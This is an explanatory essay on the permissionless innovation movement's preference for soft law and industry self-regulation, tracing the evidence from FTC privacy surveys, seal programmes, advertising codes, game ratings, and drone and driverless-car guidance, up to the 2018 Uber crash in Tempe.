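# Soft law and industry self-governance as the permissionless innovation movement's alternative to regulation

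## What permissionless innovation and soft law mean

Permissionless innovation is the view that governments should allow new technologies by default and restrict them only when someone shows serious harm. Libertarian and free-market writers on American technology policy have applied it to the internet, drones, driverless cars and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Most of them still want companies to meet some expectations, but they tend to recommend soft law where others propose a statute. Soft law consists of guidance, codes, standards and commitments that create expectations the government cannot directly enforce. American agencies and companies have used it on and off since the 1990s. A recent example is the safety accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026.

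The best known of these writers is Adam Thierer. He directed telecommunications studies at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, then spent 12 years at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University in Virginia. In 2022 he joined the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, and he was still there in November 2026, when he co-wrote its *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026). Jennifer Huddleston, a former research fellow at the Mercatus Center, is now senior fellow in technology policy at the Cato Institute, where the field has grown from telecommunications to include AI, antitrust, online speech and data privacy. Ryan Hagemann ran technology policy at the Niskanen Center, also a Washington think tank, and the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian lawyers' network, lists him as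 a technology policy executive at IBM. In 2018 the three published "Soft Law for Hard Problems", which turned their advice into a general theory. These writers are a movement only in a loose sense, since they share employers, co-authors and a vocabulary, but no organisation represents them all.

### The default and its exception

Thierer did not coin the phrase "permissionless innovation" and could not find out who did. In *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017), a talk published on the technology policy blog Technology Liberation Front, he noted that people sometimes credit Grace Hopper, the computer scientist and US Navy rear admiral. Hopper said that it is easier to ask forgiveness than to get permission, but she seems never to have used the phrase "permissionless innovation."

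The usual definition comes from Thierer's *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), a short book that the Mercatus Center published and that he expanded in 2016. The revised edition opens with what he calls the permission question, which is whether inventors must seek the blessing of public officials before they develop and deploy something new. He answers that experiments with new technologies and business models "should generally be permitted by default" unless opponents make a compelling case that an experiment will seriously harm society. Otherwise, society deals with problems if and when they appear.

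The precautionary principle is the opposite default, under which a new technology is not allowed until its developers show that it is safe. Thierer describes a severe version, in which developers must prove that they will cause no harm to individuals, groups, cultural norms or existing laws. He conceded in the 2017 talk that the principle takes many forms and that its critics sometimes make it sound more rigid than it is. He also conceded that neither camp has an agreed definition of technological harm, although both defaults depend on one.

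The case for the permissive default rests largely on the harm done by delay, which is hard to see because nobody can count the products that never appeared. Thierer's book gives one visible example. In the early 2000s Free World Dialup, an American start-up that offered free voice calls over the internet, asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to confirm that the rules for telephone companies did not apply to it. The FCC agreed after 18 months, which was quick by its standards. Meanwhile, Skype's founders, working abroad, had gone ahead without asking. Free World Dialup eventually closed. The story shows how a firm can lose its market even when the regulator rules in its favor, though it comes from the company's former lawyer, Jonathan Askin, and a start-up can fail for many reasons.

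Readers of the first edition mostly wanted to know when precaution does make sense, so Thierer added a section to answer them. He does not object to governments restricting the possession of uranium and bazookas. He says precaution may be right when a harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, but generally not when it is improbable, psychological, distant, reversible or trivial. He suggests calling this narrower form of precaution the "anti-catastrophe principle". Many feared harms meet some of his conditions but not others, such as a disaster that is irreversible but remote, or catastrophic but of unknown probability. Thierer leaves these cases to benefit-cost analysis, in which officials weigh a rule's expected benefits against its costs, including the innovations it would prevent. He adds that under this analysis, officials generally should not act early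 unless they have exhausted every other option.

Those other options take up much of the book's last chapter. Thierer places the possible responses to a technological risk along a line. Prohibition is at one end, followed by anticipatory regulation, such as licences and mandates that apply before any harm occurs. He attributes both to the precautionary mindset. He puts "resiliency" on the permissionless side, and it includes education, labelling, tools that let people protect themselves and, in his words, "perhaps even industry self-regulation and best practices". Adaptation, in which people learn to live with a risk through experience and changing social norms, is at the far end.

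His examples of education include school lessons in digital literacy and public campaigns like Smokey Bear's on preventing forest fires. His main example of best practices is "privacy by design", which means building protections into a product before its launch. He cites the growth of the profession that does this work. The International Association of Privacy Professionals began in 2000 and grew from a few hundred members to almost 14,000 by 2013. He thinks government may encourage such practices but should not make them compulsory.

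Thierer would also keep a good deal of law, most of which applies after the fact. People can sue over defective products, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can pursue unfair or deceptive conduct. When companies make promises to the public about a new product, he writes, they "can and should be held to them". A company's voluntary promise can therefore gain some legal force once customers have relied on it.

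### Hard law, soft law and the forms between

Hard law consists of the statutes, regulations and court rulings that the state can enforce. *Soft Law in U.S. ICT Sectors* (Thierer 2020), a study of information and communications technology, defines hard law as binding measures that officials formally issue through accepted procedures. For example, many American states have "Peeping Tom" laws, which allow the state to punish someone who spies into a neighbour's home. Repealing a regulation is also hard law under Thierer's definition, because it requires the same formal process.

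Soft law is less clearly defined. The legal scholars Gary Marchant and Braden Allenby describe it as arrangements that "create substantive expectations that are not directly enforceable", and Hagemann uses their wording in the American Action Forum's *What Policymakers Need to Know About "Soft Law"*. Agency guidance, workshops, codes of conduct, technical standards and private certification all fit this description. So does the US Department of Transportation's guidance on driverless cars, in which the department sets out what it expects of manufacturers and leaves formal rules for later. Thierer's classification has changed over time. His 2016 chart of responses to risk puts "industry guidance" next to licences and mandates, on the precautionary side. By 2020, he was listing agency guidance documents first among the forms of soft law.

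Self-regulation is narrower than soft law. An industry writes its own rules and applies them to itself, as film studios and video game publishers do with the ratings that tell parents what a film or game contains. Much soft law involves more government, an arrangement Thierer sums up with the saying that government steers and industry rows. Officials may convene the talks, suggest the subject, or hint at legislation if the talks produce nothing.

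In a multistakeholder process, companies, civil society groups and often officials try to negotiate a voluntary code. Hagemann believes this process gives soft law its legitimacy, because a code that has survived argument among rivals and critics deserves compliance more than one a trade association drafted alone. These processes vary widely in whether they make decisions or only hold discussions, and in whether they have membership rules or admit anyone.

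One such process ended the US government's special role in running the domain name system, which matches names that people can remember to the numerical addresses that computers use. The government announced in 1998 that it planned to give up this role, and the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit body in California, was to take over. Groups from around the world later spent two years negotiating the terms of the transfer, and the government's contract with ICANN expired on 30 September 2016. Lawrence Strickling and Jonah Force Hill, two former Commerce Department officials, called the change the most successful demonstration of the multistakeholder approach in history. They are not neutral judges, since they helped to guide it. The conditions were also favourable, because engineers had been settling the internet's technical standards by consensus for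 years and nearly everyone involved wanted the network to keep working. Companies negotiating limits on their own products have less reason to agree.

### The pacing problem

Thierer and his co-authors argue that soft law burdens business less, but they rely at least as much on the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to change faster than legislatures and agencies can make rules. Thierer traces this problem to three causes in an essay that the Technology Liberation Front (2018) republished.

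One cause is that digital technologies build on each other while their costs fall sharply. The price of moving data across the internet fell from about $1,200 per megabit per second in 1998 to two cents in 2017. Sequencing a human genome once cost over $100 million and had dropped below $1,000 by the time he wrote. Another cause is public demand, because people adopt new devices quickly and then resist attempts to take them away. The last cause is within government, where old rules pile up and agencies lose the ability to adapt. Thierer's 2020 article cites an analysis by the consulting firm Deloitte that found 67 percent of federal regulations had never been updated.

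Huddleston (2019) observes in *Soft Law and Emerging Technology in the States* that slow government sometimes lets a technology emerge without undue restriction and sometimes blocks its adoption. An outdated rule may forbid a new product by accident, as when a vehicle code assumes a human driver. Deregulation also needs legislation or formal rulemaking, and Thierer notes that it has stalled for the same reasons as new regulation. He therefore presents soft law as a fallback both for those who wanted stricter statutes and for those who wanted old ones repealed.

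Thierer's endorsement of soft law is therefore less enthusiastic than it may seem. In *Governing Emerging Technology* (2022), he calls it "our second-best option". In the 2017 talk, he adapted Churchill's remark about democracy, describing soft law as the worst form of technological governance except for all the others. He also guessed that many innovators who joined multistakeholder talks would have preferred not to take part at all.

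Critics object that soft law is hard to enforce. The Mercatus Center's *Soft Law*, a summary of Thierer's later work, replies that where technology has developed faster than legislation, there may be no applicable law at all. That is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that a good statute is always available. In the 2018 essay, Thierer goes further and says that the pacing problem makes worries about lax or abusive soft law "increasingly irrelevant". This does not follow, because companies don't necessarily comply with a code just because it was quick to write. Only the record of particular codes can show whether they do.

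### Frontier safety frameworks and the consistency argument

AI developers now write their own voluntary codes. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for in frontier models, the most capable models of the day, and what it will do if it finds them. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has the typical parts. In the September 2025 version, the company defines "critical capability levels", thresholds at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company adds protections. These levels cover help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and the acceleration or automation of AI research. A more exploratory part deals with models that might undermine human control.

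Google DeepMind tests its models periodically to notice when one is approaching a threshold. If a model reaches a threshold, the company tightens security to keep outsiders from stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and adds safeguards against misuse. Before a general release, it prepares a safety case for internal review, which is a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It also says it aims to inform the authorities if a model past a threshold poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

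Google DeepMind chooses the thresholds and judges whether its own protections are sufficient, so the framework is self-regulation. It is also precautionary, because past a certain point the company holds a model back until it is satisfied that release is safe. Thierer's book allows for that combination. He objects to precaution as public policy but writes that precautionary steps may be far wiser when individuals, families or businesses take them on their own. In a 2022 essay on AI for the Technology Liberation Front, he also asked for stronger soft law, "perhaps through better voluntary certification and auditing regimes".

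The consistency argument relies on passages like these. For decades, these writers have recommended using voluntary codes, published best practices and negotiated standards instead of statutes. Frontier safety frameworks are voluntary codes, so to be consistent, these writers must now endorse them.

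## 1997 to 2016: voluntary codes for internet privacy and content

The earliest internet codes these writers cite grew out of a Clinton administration policy. On 1 July 1997, the White House published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which set out how the federal government would treat business on the internet. Eighteen agencies had worked on it under Ira Magaziner, a senior adviser to the president. Magaziner described it as a commitment by government not to act, according to *Administration Calls For No New Tax Or Regulation Of Internet* (1997), a law firm's newsletter.

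The first of its five principles is that the private sector should lead. The administration wrote that public money had helped to build the early internet, but private companies had driven its growth, and a market would produce more innovation and lower prices than a regulated industry. Governments should therefore encourage self-regulation "wherever appropriate" and, where possible, leave private bodies to organise any necessary common standards. Under the other principles, governments should avoid undue restrictions, keep any necessary law simple and predictable, stop assuming that the rules for telephones and broadcasting fit the internet, and treat online trade consistently across borders. The administration also described an early version of the pacing problem, warning that attempts to regulate such a fast-moving business were "likely to be outmoded by the time they are finally enacted".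 President Clinton directed the heads of federal agencies to follow the same principles (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1997).

Thierer calls the Framework a sea change, and in a 2012 *Forbes* column marking its fifteenth anniversary, he described its principles in the title as "the perfect paradigm". The Framework appealed to libertarian writers because a Democratic president had made the permissive default official policy and had named self-regulation as the first response to problems. Thierer argues that the Obama and Trump administrations kept this approach. He finds the same ideas in the internet policy principles issued in 2011 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries.

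The administration put conditions on its support, which Thierer's history of the period does not mention. It preferred private efforts to government regulation on privacy, but said that if these did not protect people effectively, "we will reevaluate this policy". It singled out the collection of information from children as a problem that might require government action. It also wanted a good deal of law in other areas, including stronger copyright treaties, uniform rules for online contracts and the prosecution of fraud. The Framework is therefore a precedent for trying voluntary codes first and then checking whether they have worked. The FTC did most of this checking on privacy.

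### What websites told their visitors

The FTC judged websites against four principles, the fair information practices, which government bodies in the United States, Canada and Europe had developed since 1973. Notice means telling people what information a site collects and how the site uses it. Choice means letting them refuse uses other than the one they gave the information for. Access means letting them see and correct their own records, and security means taking reasonable steps to protect the data. The Commission also thought that any scheme, public or private, needed a reliable way to punish violations.

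*Privacy Online* (Landesberg, Levin and colleagues, 1998) reported the agency's first survey, which covered more than 1,400 sites. In the survey's random sample of 674 sites, which represented all American commercial websites, 92 percent collected personal information, but only 14 percent gave any notice of what they did with it, and about 2 percent had a comprehensive privacy policy. Of the sites aimed at children, 89 percent collected personal information from children, and 23 percent told them to ask a parent first. The researchers also read trade associations' guidelines for their members, which generally encouraged notice and some choice but had no provisions for access, security or enforcement.

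The Federal Trade Commission asked Congress for a law on children's privacy, and Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act four months later. The Commission gave industry more time to protect everyone else's privacy voluntarily. In 1999 Mary Culnan, a professor at Georgetown University, ran similar surveys and found that many more sites posted information about privacy. The Commission's *Self-Regulation and Privacy Online* (1999), backed by a majority of the commissioners, again advised Congress to wait.

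The Federal Trade Commission then ran a second survey of its own in February and March 2000, of sites with at least 39,000 visitors a month. Its report, *Privacy Online* (2000), gives separate results for a random sample of 335 of these sites and for 91 of the 100 busiest sites on the web.

| Share of sites | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, any privacy statement | 14% | 66% | 88% |
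| Random sample, all four practices at least in part | – | 10% | 20% |
| Busiest sites, any privacy statement | 71% | 93% | 100% |
| Busiest sites, all four practices at least in part | – | 22% | 42% |

The rise from 14 to 88 percent overstates the change, because the 1998 sample represented all commercial sites, while the later samples represented only well-visited ones. But the busiest sites also improved. Within two years, posting some kind of privacy statement had become normal without a general law.

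The statements often contained little information. Staff counted a single line such as "This is a Secure Order Form" as a disclosure. When the Commission looked only at notice and choice, which are easier to provide than access, 41 percent of the random sample met the standard. The survey recorded only what sites told their visitors and did not test what they did with the data. Commissioner Leary (2000) worried in *The Federal Trade Commission's May 2000 Report To Congress on Online Privacy* that the growing number of statements could do harm, because people might take any mention of privacy to mean that a site protected it well.

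In May 2000 the Commission concluded, by three votes to two, that self-regulation had fallen short. It asked Congress to require consumer websites to follow all four practices. An agency would set the details, and industry programmes would keep a role.

Orson Swindle, another commissioner, thought the recommendation "embarrassingly flawed". *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle* pointed out that the 1999 and 2000 surveys had scored sites differently. On the most comparable scoring, 25 percent of the random sample and 57 percent of the busiest sites now covered all four practices, which was much faster progress than the Commission had reported. Swindle also objected that the majority had ignored the costs of a law. One lawyer expected clients to spend between $60,000 and $100,000 a year to comply with the new children's privacy rules, and some small companies had already stopped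 serving children. The majority had complained that self-regulation could not ensure that the whole market would follow the industry's leaders. Swindle questioned whether it ever had, and argued that no survey result could meet such a standard.

That last objection is a good one, but it applies more to the Commission's reasoning than to its evidence. Most well-visited sites did not meet the combined standard for notice and choice, so the failures were widespread. Congress did not pass the law, and in 2020 the United States still had no general privacy statute.

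### Enforcing a company's own promise

American privacy protection therefore came to depend heavily on companies' voluntary promises. If a company breaks its published privacy policy, the Commission can sue it for deception. More often the company settles and signs a consent decree, a binding agreement about its future conduct. Thierer counts hundreds of privacy and data security cases over two decades, including ones against Google, Facebook, Twitter and Microsoft. Some legal scholars call these settlements a "new common law of privacy".

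Swindle cited this power as a reason no new law was necessary. But the Federal Trade Commission told Congress in 2000 that it generally could not require a company to publish a privacy policy or follow the fair information practices. A company could therefore limit its legal risk by promising little, or by having a careful lawyer write a policy that permitted almost anything. Thierer worries instead that the agency may go beyond a company's own promises and hold it to best practices that never went through formal rulemaking.

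### Privacy seals

Seal programmes were the industry's main attempt to enforce its own rules. A website that paid a fee, agreed to follow certain practices and submitted to monitoring could display a seal as a sign that visitors could trust it. TRUSTe, the first of these programmes, grew from about 500 sites in 1999 to more than 1,200 in 2000. The Better Business Bureau, a long-established network of consumer complaint bodies, had licensed its own seal to over 450 sites. But the 2000 survey found seals on only 8 percent of the random sample and 45 percent of the busiest sites. The Commission concluded that self-regulation had no real enforcement. Swindle replied that a seal on nearly half of the busiest sites was a respectable start.

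In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), Benjamin Edelman, an economist then at Harvard Business School, examined a larger problem, whether the seals meant anything. He compared websites that had a TRUSTe seal with a large number that did not, using ratings from SiteAdvisor, which ran automated tests for spam, spyware and similar abuses. By this measure, 5.4 percent of the TRUSTe sites were untrustworthy, against 2.5 percent of the others. Edelman attributed this to adverse selection. TRUSTe did little to verify what applicants told it, so a dubious site could get a seal easily, and it had more to gain from one than a reputable company did. Sites with the Better Business Bureau's seal, which was harder to get, were slightly more trustworthy than average.

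In the study, about 19 in 20 TRUSTe-certified sites passed SiteAdvisor's tests. Those tests did not measure whether a site followed its privacy policy, which is what TRUSTe certified. But a seal is useful only if it helps people tell good sites from bad ones, and someone who relied on TRUSTe's seal would have done worse than someone who ignored it.

In November 2014 the FTC brought a case against TRUSTe itself. The company had told the public that it rechecked every certified site each year. The Commission alleged that it had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. It also alleged that TRUSTe had let clients keep describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle. The law on deception had worked as its defenders said it would, but only after the alleged failures had gone on for about seven years. The websites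 that paid TRUSTe had little reason to complain about lax inspections.

### The advertising networks' code

Seals covered websites that people had chosen to visit, but advertising networks used cookies, small files stored in a person's browser, to follow people across the many sites where the networks placed advertisements. Most people had never heard of these companies and could not take their business elsewhere. At a government workshop in November 1999, the leading networks promised to write a code. They published it in July 2000 as the Network Advertising Initiative (NAI), a group that included DoubleClick and 24/7 Media. The code let people opt out of tracking for targeted advertising, and TRUSTe became its outside enforcer.

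The commissioners unanimously applauded the code. They found that its rules "reasonably implement the fair information practice principles", according to *Privacy Standards Emerge for Online Profiling*, a summary by the law firm WilmerHale. The Federal Trade Commission nevertheless called for a law to back the code. Jodie Bernstein, who ran its consumer protection bureau, explained in the E-Commerce Times' *FTC Backs Away from Net Privacy Regulation* that NAI members had over 90 percent of the market and a law would bind the rest. Swindle (2000) dissented again and asked why the government would not give a promising industry effort a chance.

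Congress passed no such law, so the code was tried without one. Seven years later the World Privacy Forum, a privacy research and advocacy group, reviewed the results in *The National Advertising Initiative*, a report whose title gets the NAI's name wrong. The NAI had 12 members in November 2000 but only two in 2002 and 2003. Companies had left and rejoined without any apparent consequence. From 2002 the NAI also admitted associate members, who did not have to follow the code, and in 2005 and 2006 they outnumbered the full members. TRUSTe was an associate member in 2005, when it was also supposed to be enforcing the code.

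The World Privacy Forum found that public reporting had shrunk as well. In March 2002 TRUSTe reported on 30 complaints about opt-outs. By 2005 it reported only the total number of issues it had resolved, and by 2007 its reports had no specific figures for the NAI.

The World Privacy Forum wanted stronger protection than the code offered, and a count of firms does not measure market share. Internet advertising also collapsed after 2000, and some networks failed as a result. These points do not explain why the NAI admitted members who were exempt from its rules. People inside the industry were worried too. Alan Chapell, an advertising expert, told a 2007 conference that at least 50 companies claimed to do behavioural targeting but only about ten were full NAI members.

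The opt-out had technical weaknesses. A person had to visit the NAI's website and tick a box for each company, and the site would then place a cookie that recorded the refusal. Deleting cookies later also deleted the refusal. When the World Privacy Forum tried the system on different computers and browsers, it often failed to place the cookies. The NAI's director, Trevor Hughes, replied in ClickZ's *States Could Target Behavioral Sector as Industry Battles for Self-Regulation* that the tool managed only one kind of marketing and was never a solution for every practice. That was true, but other practices had since become common. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group in Washington, found companies using a different type of file, the Flash cookie, to override people's choice not to be tracked (CDT 2008). The industry's rules did not prohibit this. A voluntary code can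 fall behind technology, as a statute can, if the companies that wrote it don't want to update it.

The NAI's code gained some legal force in 2012, when Google agreed to pay $22.5 million over tracking in Apple's Safari browser. The FTC alleged that Google had placed advertising cookies after telling Safari users that it would not, and had falsely claimed to follow the code. The Commission usually cannot seek a fine for a first deception, but it could in this case because Google was already under a consent decree from an earlier one.

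### Game ratings and website labels

Voluntary ratings for video games worked much better. In the early 1990s members of Congress held hearings on violent games and proposed restrictions. The industry responded in 1994 by creating the Entertainment Software Rating Board, which assigns each game an age rating and describes its content. Thierer notes that Sony, Microsoft and Nintendo then built controls into their consoles that let parents block games by rating. Several states passed laws restricting sales to minors, but courts struck them down, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2011 that such laws violated freedom of speech, which left voluntary ratings as the main option.

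The FTC tested whether shops enforced the industry's voluntary video game ratings by sending unaccompanied 13- to 16-year-olds to buy games rated M, for players aged 17 and over. In 2000, 85 percent of them succeeded. The share fell to 69 percent in 2003, 42 percent in 2006, 20 percent in 2008 and 13 percent in 2010, and was still 13 percent in 2012. Voluntary film and music labels were enforced less strictly. In the 2012 test, 24 percent of the children got into R-rated films and 47 percent bought music with a parental advisory label.

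These figures are some of the best evidence on any American voluntary code, because they measure what shops did and come from an outside body that repeated the same test for over a decade. They do not show how much of the improvement came from the industry's own efforts, because shops also knew that the government was checking and would publish the results, and politicians were proposing laws for much of the period. The tests covered only purchases in shops, so they provide little evidence about games that children download.

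Similar labels for websites failed. Microsoft, AOL, British Telecom and others formed the Internet Content Rating Association in 1999 so that websites could label their own content and parents could set their browsers to filter it. Few sites took part, so parents had to either block most of the web or allow all unlabelled sites, which made the filter useless. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, had the same trouble with privacy labels. It then tried to agree on Do Not Track, a browser setting that would let users ask websites not to track them, but the effort failed because industry and privacy advocates could not agree on what the setting should mean.

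Thierer thinks scale explains much of the difference. The game board rates a limited number of commercial products and needed the cooperation of only a few large companies, whereas the web has countless publishers and no equivalent of a console maker. He finds it ironic that soft law, which its supporters praise as decentralised, seems to need powerful companies to work. Cost probably matters as well, since refusing to sell a game to a 14-year-old loses a shop one sale, while an advertising network that stopped tracking people would have lost much of its business.

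### Codes negotiated at the Commerce Department

The Obama administration tried to combine voluntary codes with a statute. In 2012 the White House proposed a Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights and asked companies and civil society groups to negotiate codes that would apply it to particular technologies. The FTC could then enforce a code against any company that publicly adopted it. Congress did not pass the bill of rights, but the negotiations went ahead under the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the Commerce Department that advises the president on communications policy.

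The first of these processes, on mobile apps, began in July 2012 and took a year to produce a code. An app that followed the code would show users a short notice listing the kinds of sensitive data it collected, such as contacts, location and health information, and the kinds of outside companies that received the data. The notice would not limit what an app could collect. At the last meeting, in July 2013, the participants agreed to start testing the code but did not commit to using it. Lookout, a mobile security company, built a notice on this model and released the software for others to use, but no major app store required one. Thierer counts the process among those that reached consensus, but gives no figures for how many developers adopted the code. A later NTIA process produced voluntary privacy practices for drones.

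The talks on facial recognition began in 2014 and went worse. In June 2015 nine privacy and consumer advocates, including the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, left together. Thierer writes that they wanted companies to accept "comprehensive restraints" on the technology. The advocates described a narrower dispute in their joint statement. They said that people should be able to walk down a public street without having companies they had never heard of identify them by name, and that the advocates could not get agreement even on that.

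The remaining participants, mostly companies and trade associations, published recommendations in 2016 that encouraged companies to be open about their use of facial recognition, keep the data secure and give people some control over sharing it. The recommendations included no general rule that companies must ask permission before identifying someone. Companies were free to ignore them, and Thierer names none that adopted them. Hagemann defends the multistakeholder process on the grounds that a code earns legitimacy by surviving argument with critics, but that defence does not apply to these recommendations because the critics had left.

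### What each side concluded

In the 2020 article, Thierer calls the film and game ratings relatively effective and describes the website labels and Do Not Track as failures. He concludes that soft law is more likely to get lasting results on technical matters, such as domain names, than on contested values like privacy and online safety. He also advises negotiators to accept small wins and avoid "maximalist demands". He drew these lessons two years after publishing a general theory of soft law with Hagemann and Huddleston.

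Thierer says it is impossible to know whether the FTC's reports, workshops and guidance changed what companies did with personal data, but that they seem to have had some effect. His main evidence is the continued growth of the privacy profession, whose international association went from 20,000 members in 2015 to 50,000 in 2019. That shows companies were hiring people to work on privacy, but the European Union's strict data protection law also took effect in 2018. Thierer acknowledges that companies were also responding to foreign laws and that nobody has separated the two effects.

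Thierer's general defence of soft law is that the alternative may be no law at all. Privacy advocates reply that voluntary codes are part of the reason there was none. The Center for Digital Democracy, a consumer privacy group that also left the facial recognition talks, argued that industry's claims for self-regulation were the main reason Congress had failed to act. It described the result as a decade of "self-regulatory failure".

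The history gives some support to both. Congress ignored requests for a general privacy law from the FTC in 2000 and the White House in 2012, so such a law was never close to passing and may well have failed even without a voluntary code. But Congress had passed the children's privacy law within four months of the FTC's 1998 report, so it could act quickly on the internet when it wanted to. Industry's promises did cause some delay. In 1998 and 1999 the FTC cited promising private efforts when it advised Congress not to pass a general law. By the time the FTC changed its mind, the advertising networks had a new code to offer.

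## 2012 to 2026: guidance for drones and driverless cars

The movement gave the same advice for drones and driverless cars, which can injure people. These machines also came under agencies with more power over them than the FTC had over privacy. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides who may fly in American airspace and on what terms. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, sets safety standards for cars and can order manufacturers to recall defective ones. Any voluntary code for these machines therefore existed alongside binding law, though the law did not always cover the same risks.

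### Permission to fly

In 2012 Congress told the FAA to bring civilian drones safely into the national airspace by September 2015. At the time, hobbyists flew model aircraft under a voluntary FAA circular from 1981, which asked them to stay below 400 feet and to notify nearby airports. Commercial operators needed the agency's approval, which it seldom gave until 2014, when it began using a power in the 2012 law to grant exemptions case by case. The first six went to film and television companies that September, and the FAA had granted more than 5,000 by the time a general rule for small drones took effect in August 2016.

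That rule covers commercial drones under 55 pounds. The pilot must pass a written test, keep the drone in sight and normally stay below 400 feet, and anyone who wants to do more can apply for a waiver. Hobbyists gradually lost their voluntary regime as well. The FAA made them register their drones from December 2015, a court struck down the requirement in 2017, and Congress restored it the same year. In January 2021 the agency published its remote identification rule, which requires most drones to broadcast their identity and position so that officials can find the pilot. The agency began fully enforcing it in March 2024.

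Writers at the Mercatus Center objected to this binding approach. In April 2013 the FAA was choosing test sites for drones and had asked the public about privacy conditions for the sites. Jerry Brito, Eli Dourado and Thierer filed comments comparing airspace to the internet, as a platform whose best uses nobody could predict. They asked the agency not to restrict commercial drones in advance, on either privacy or flight, without evidence of actual harm.

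Dourado later challenged the safety case for strict rules. In 2016 he and Samuel Hammond, also at Mercatus, used records of bird strikes on aircraft to estimate the danger from drones weighing about two kilograms. They calculated that such drones would damage an aircraft no more than once in 1.87 million years of flight time. The estimate treats a drone like a bird of the same weight, but FAA-sponsored simulations showed in 2017 that drones do more structural damage than birds. The calculation was still a useful challenge to an agency that had restricted small drones before it had much evidence about them.

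### Privacy from the air

The FAA mostly stayed out of privacy, as the Mercatus writers had wanted. It required its test site operators to publish privacy policies, but in 2014 it refused a petition from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a Washington advocacy group, for general rules on drone surveillance. The agency considered privacy outside its safety mission. The group went to court twice and lost both times on procedural grounds, so the judges never decided whether the FAA should have acted.

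President Obama asked the NTIA in February 2015 to convene talks on drone privacy, and participants published voluntary best practices in May 2016. Under these, operators should tell people about flights and data collection where feasible, avoid deliberately recording people who have a reasonable expectation of privacy, and keep personal data no longer than necessary. The Center for Democracy and Technology, which had left the facial recognition talks a year earlier, supported the code, as did Amazon and several drone trade groups.

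Agreement was easier partly because the code required little. Many provisions have exceptions where compliance would be impractical, and news organisations may follow their own ethics rules instead. The participants said they did not intend the practices to become a legal standard, and they created no body to check compliance. The practices therefore show that critics and companies could agree on a text, but provide no evidence about how drone operators behaved.

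### Federal guidance for driverless cars

Cars had a different legal starting point. American manufacturers certify for themselves that a new model meets federal safety standards, and NHTSA investigates and enforces afterwards. The standards cover crash protection and equipment such as brakes and lamps, but not how well a computer drives. States license drivers, register vehicles and enforce traffic law. A company could therefore add an automated driving system to an ordinary car and test it on public roads, subject to state requirements.

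The Department of Transportation published its first guidance in September 2016. Its main tool was a 15-point Safety Assessment, according to METRO Magazine's *U.S. DOT issues policy for testing, deployment of automated vehicles* (2016). The department wanted developers to send NHTSA a letter explaining how they had dealt with each point at least four months before testing a new system on public roads. Submission would be voluntary, but the agency warned that it might later become compulsory.

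The department also discussed whether Congress should let it approve automated vehicles before sale, as the FAA approves new aircraft designs. Pre-market approval would have applied the precautionary principle to driverless cars.

The Trump administration replaced this guidance in September 2017 with *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, which dropped the idea of pre-market approval and the request for four months' notice. It also cut the 15 points to 12, removing privacy, ethical considerations, and registration and certification.

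The remaining points made up the voluntary safety self-assessment. A developer would describe the roads and conditions its system could handle, how the system detected and responded to other road users, what it did when something failed, and how the company had tested it. The other points were overall system safety, controls and displays, cybersecurity, crash protection, behaviour after a crash, data recording, user training, and compliance with federal, state and local law. NHTSA supplied a template and encouraged companies to publish their assessments, but did not approve them.

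The fullest review of this scheme comes from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents and has no power to regulate. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) criticizes the guidance for naming goals without explaining how to reach them. For example, developers were only "encouraged to consider whether it is reasonable and appropriate" to monitor whether a human driver was paying attention. A third version of the guidance, in October 2018, brought in the department's other transport agencies but kept the same voluntary assessment. A fourth, in January 2020, added principles for the whole federal government.

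### What Thierer and Hagemann recommended

In a 2014 Mercatus paper on removing roadblocks to driverless cars, Thierer and Hagemann urged governments to let the technology develop without new rules in advance and to leave most questions about accidents to the courts. They argued that product liability law had adapted to earlier inventions. They expected responsibility to shift from drivers to manufacturers as computers took over the driving, which would give manufacturers a strong financial reason to build safe cars.

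Thierer and Caleb Watney opposed pre-market approval in their 2016 comments to NHTSA. Crashes were killing more than 35,000 people a year on American roads, mostly because of human error, so they argued that any rule that delayed a safer replacement would lead to more deaths. The argument works only if driverless cars are safer than human drivers. Nobody had shown this in 2016, and in 2019 the NTSB was still describing greater safety as a promise of the technology. The argument also applies more to cars on sale than to prototypes, which companies test on public roads because they do not yet drive well enough.

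In his essay for the American Action Forum, Hagemann wrote that the 2018 version of the guidance "best exemplifies the soft-law approach in action". He acknowledged unspecified setbacks but credited the guidance with promoting safety and helping to avoid a patchwork of state and federal rules. He also thought soft law needed administrative oversight as a backstop against "egregious excesses".

The claim about a patchwork did not hold up. By June 2019, 29 states had some policy on automated vehicle testing and 21 had none. The NTSB found that requirements varied considerably, partly because the lack of federal rules and detailed guidance had prompted some states to write their own.

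### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system was travelling at 45 miles an hour through Tempe, Arizona. One employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the car hit her, but it classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and never as a pedestrian. It could not predict her path because it discarded the record of her earlier positions each time the classification changed, and because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

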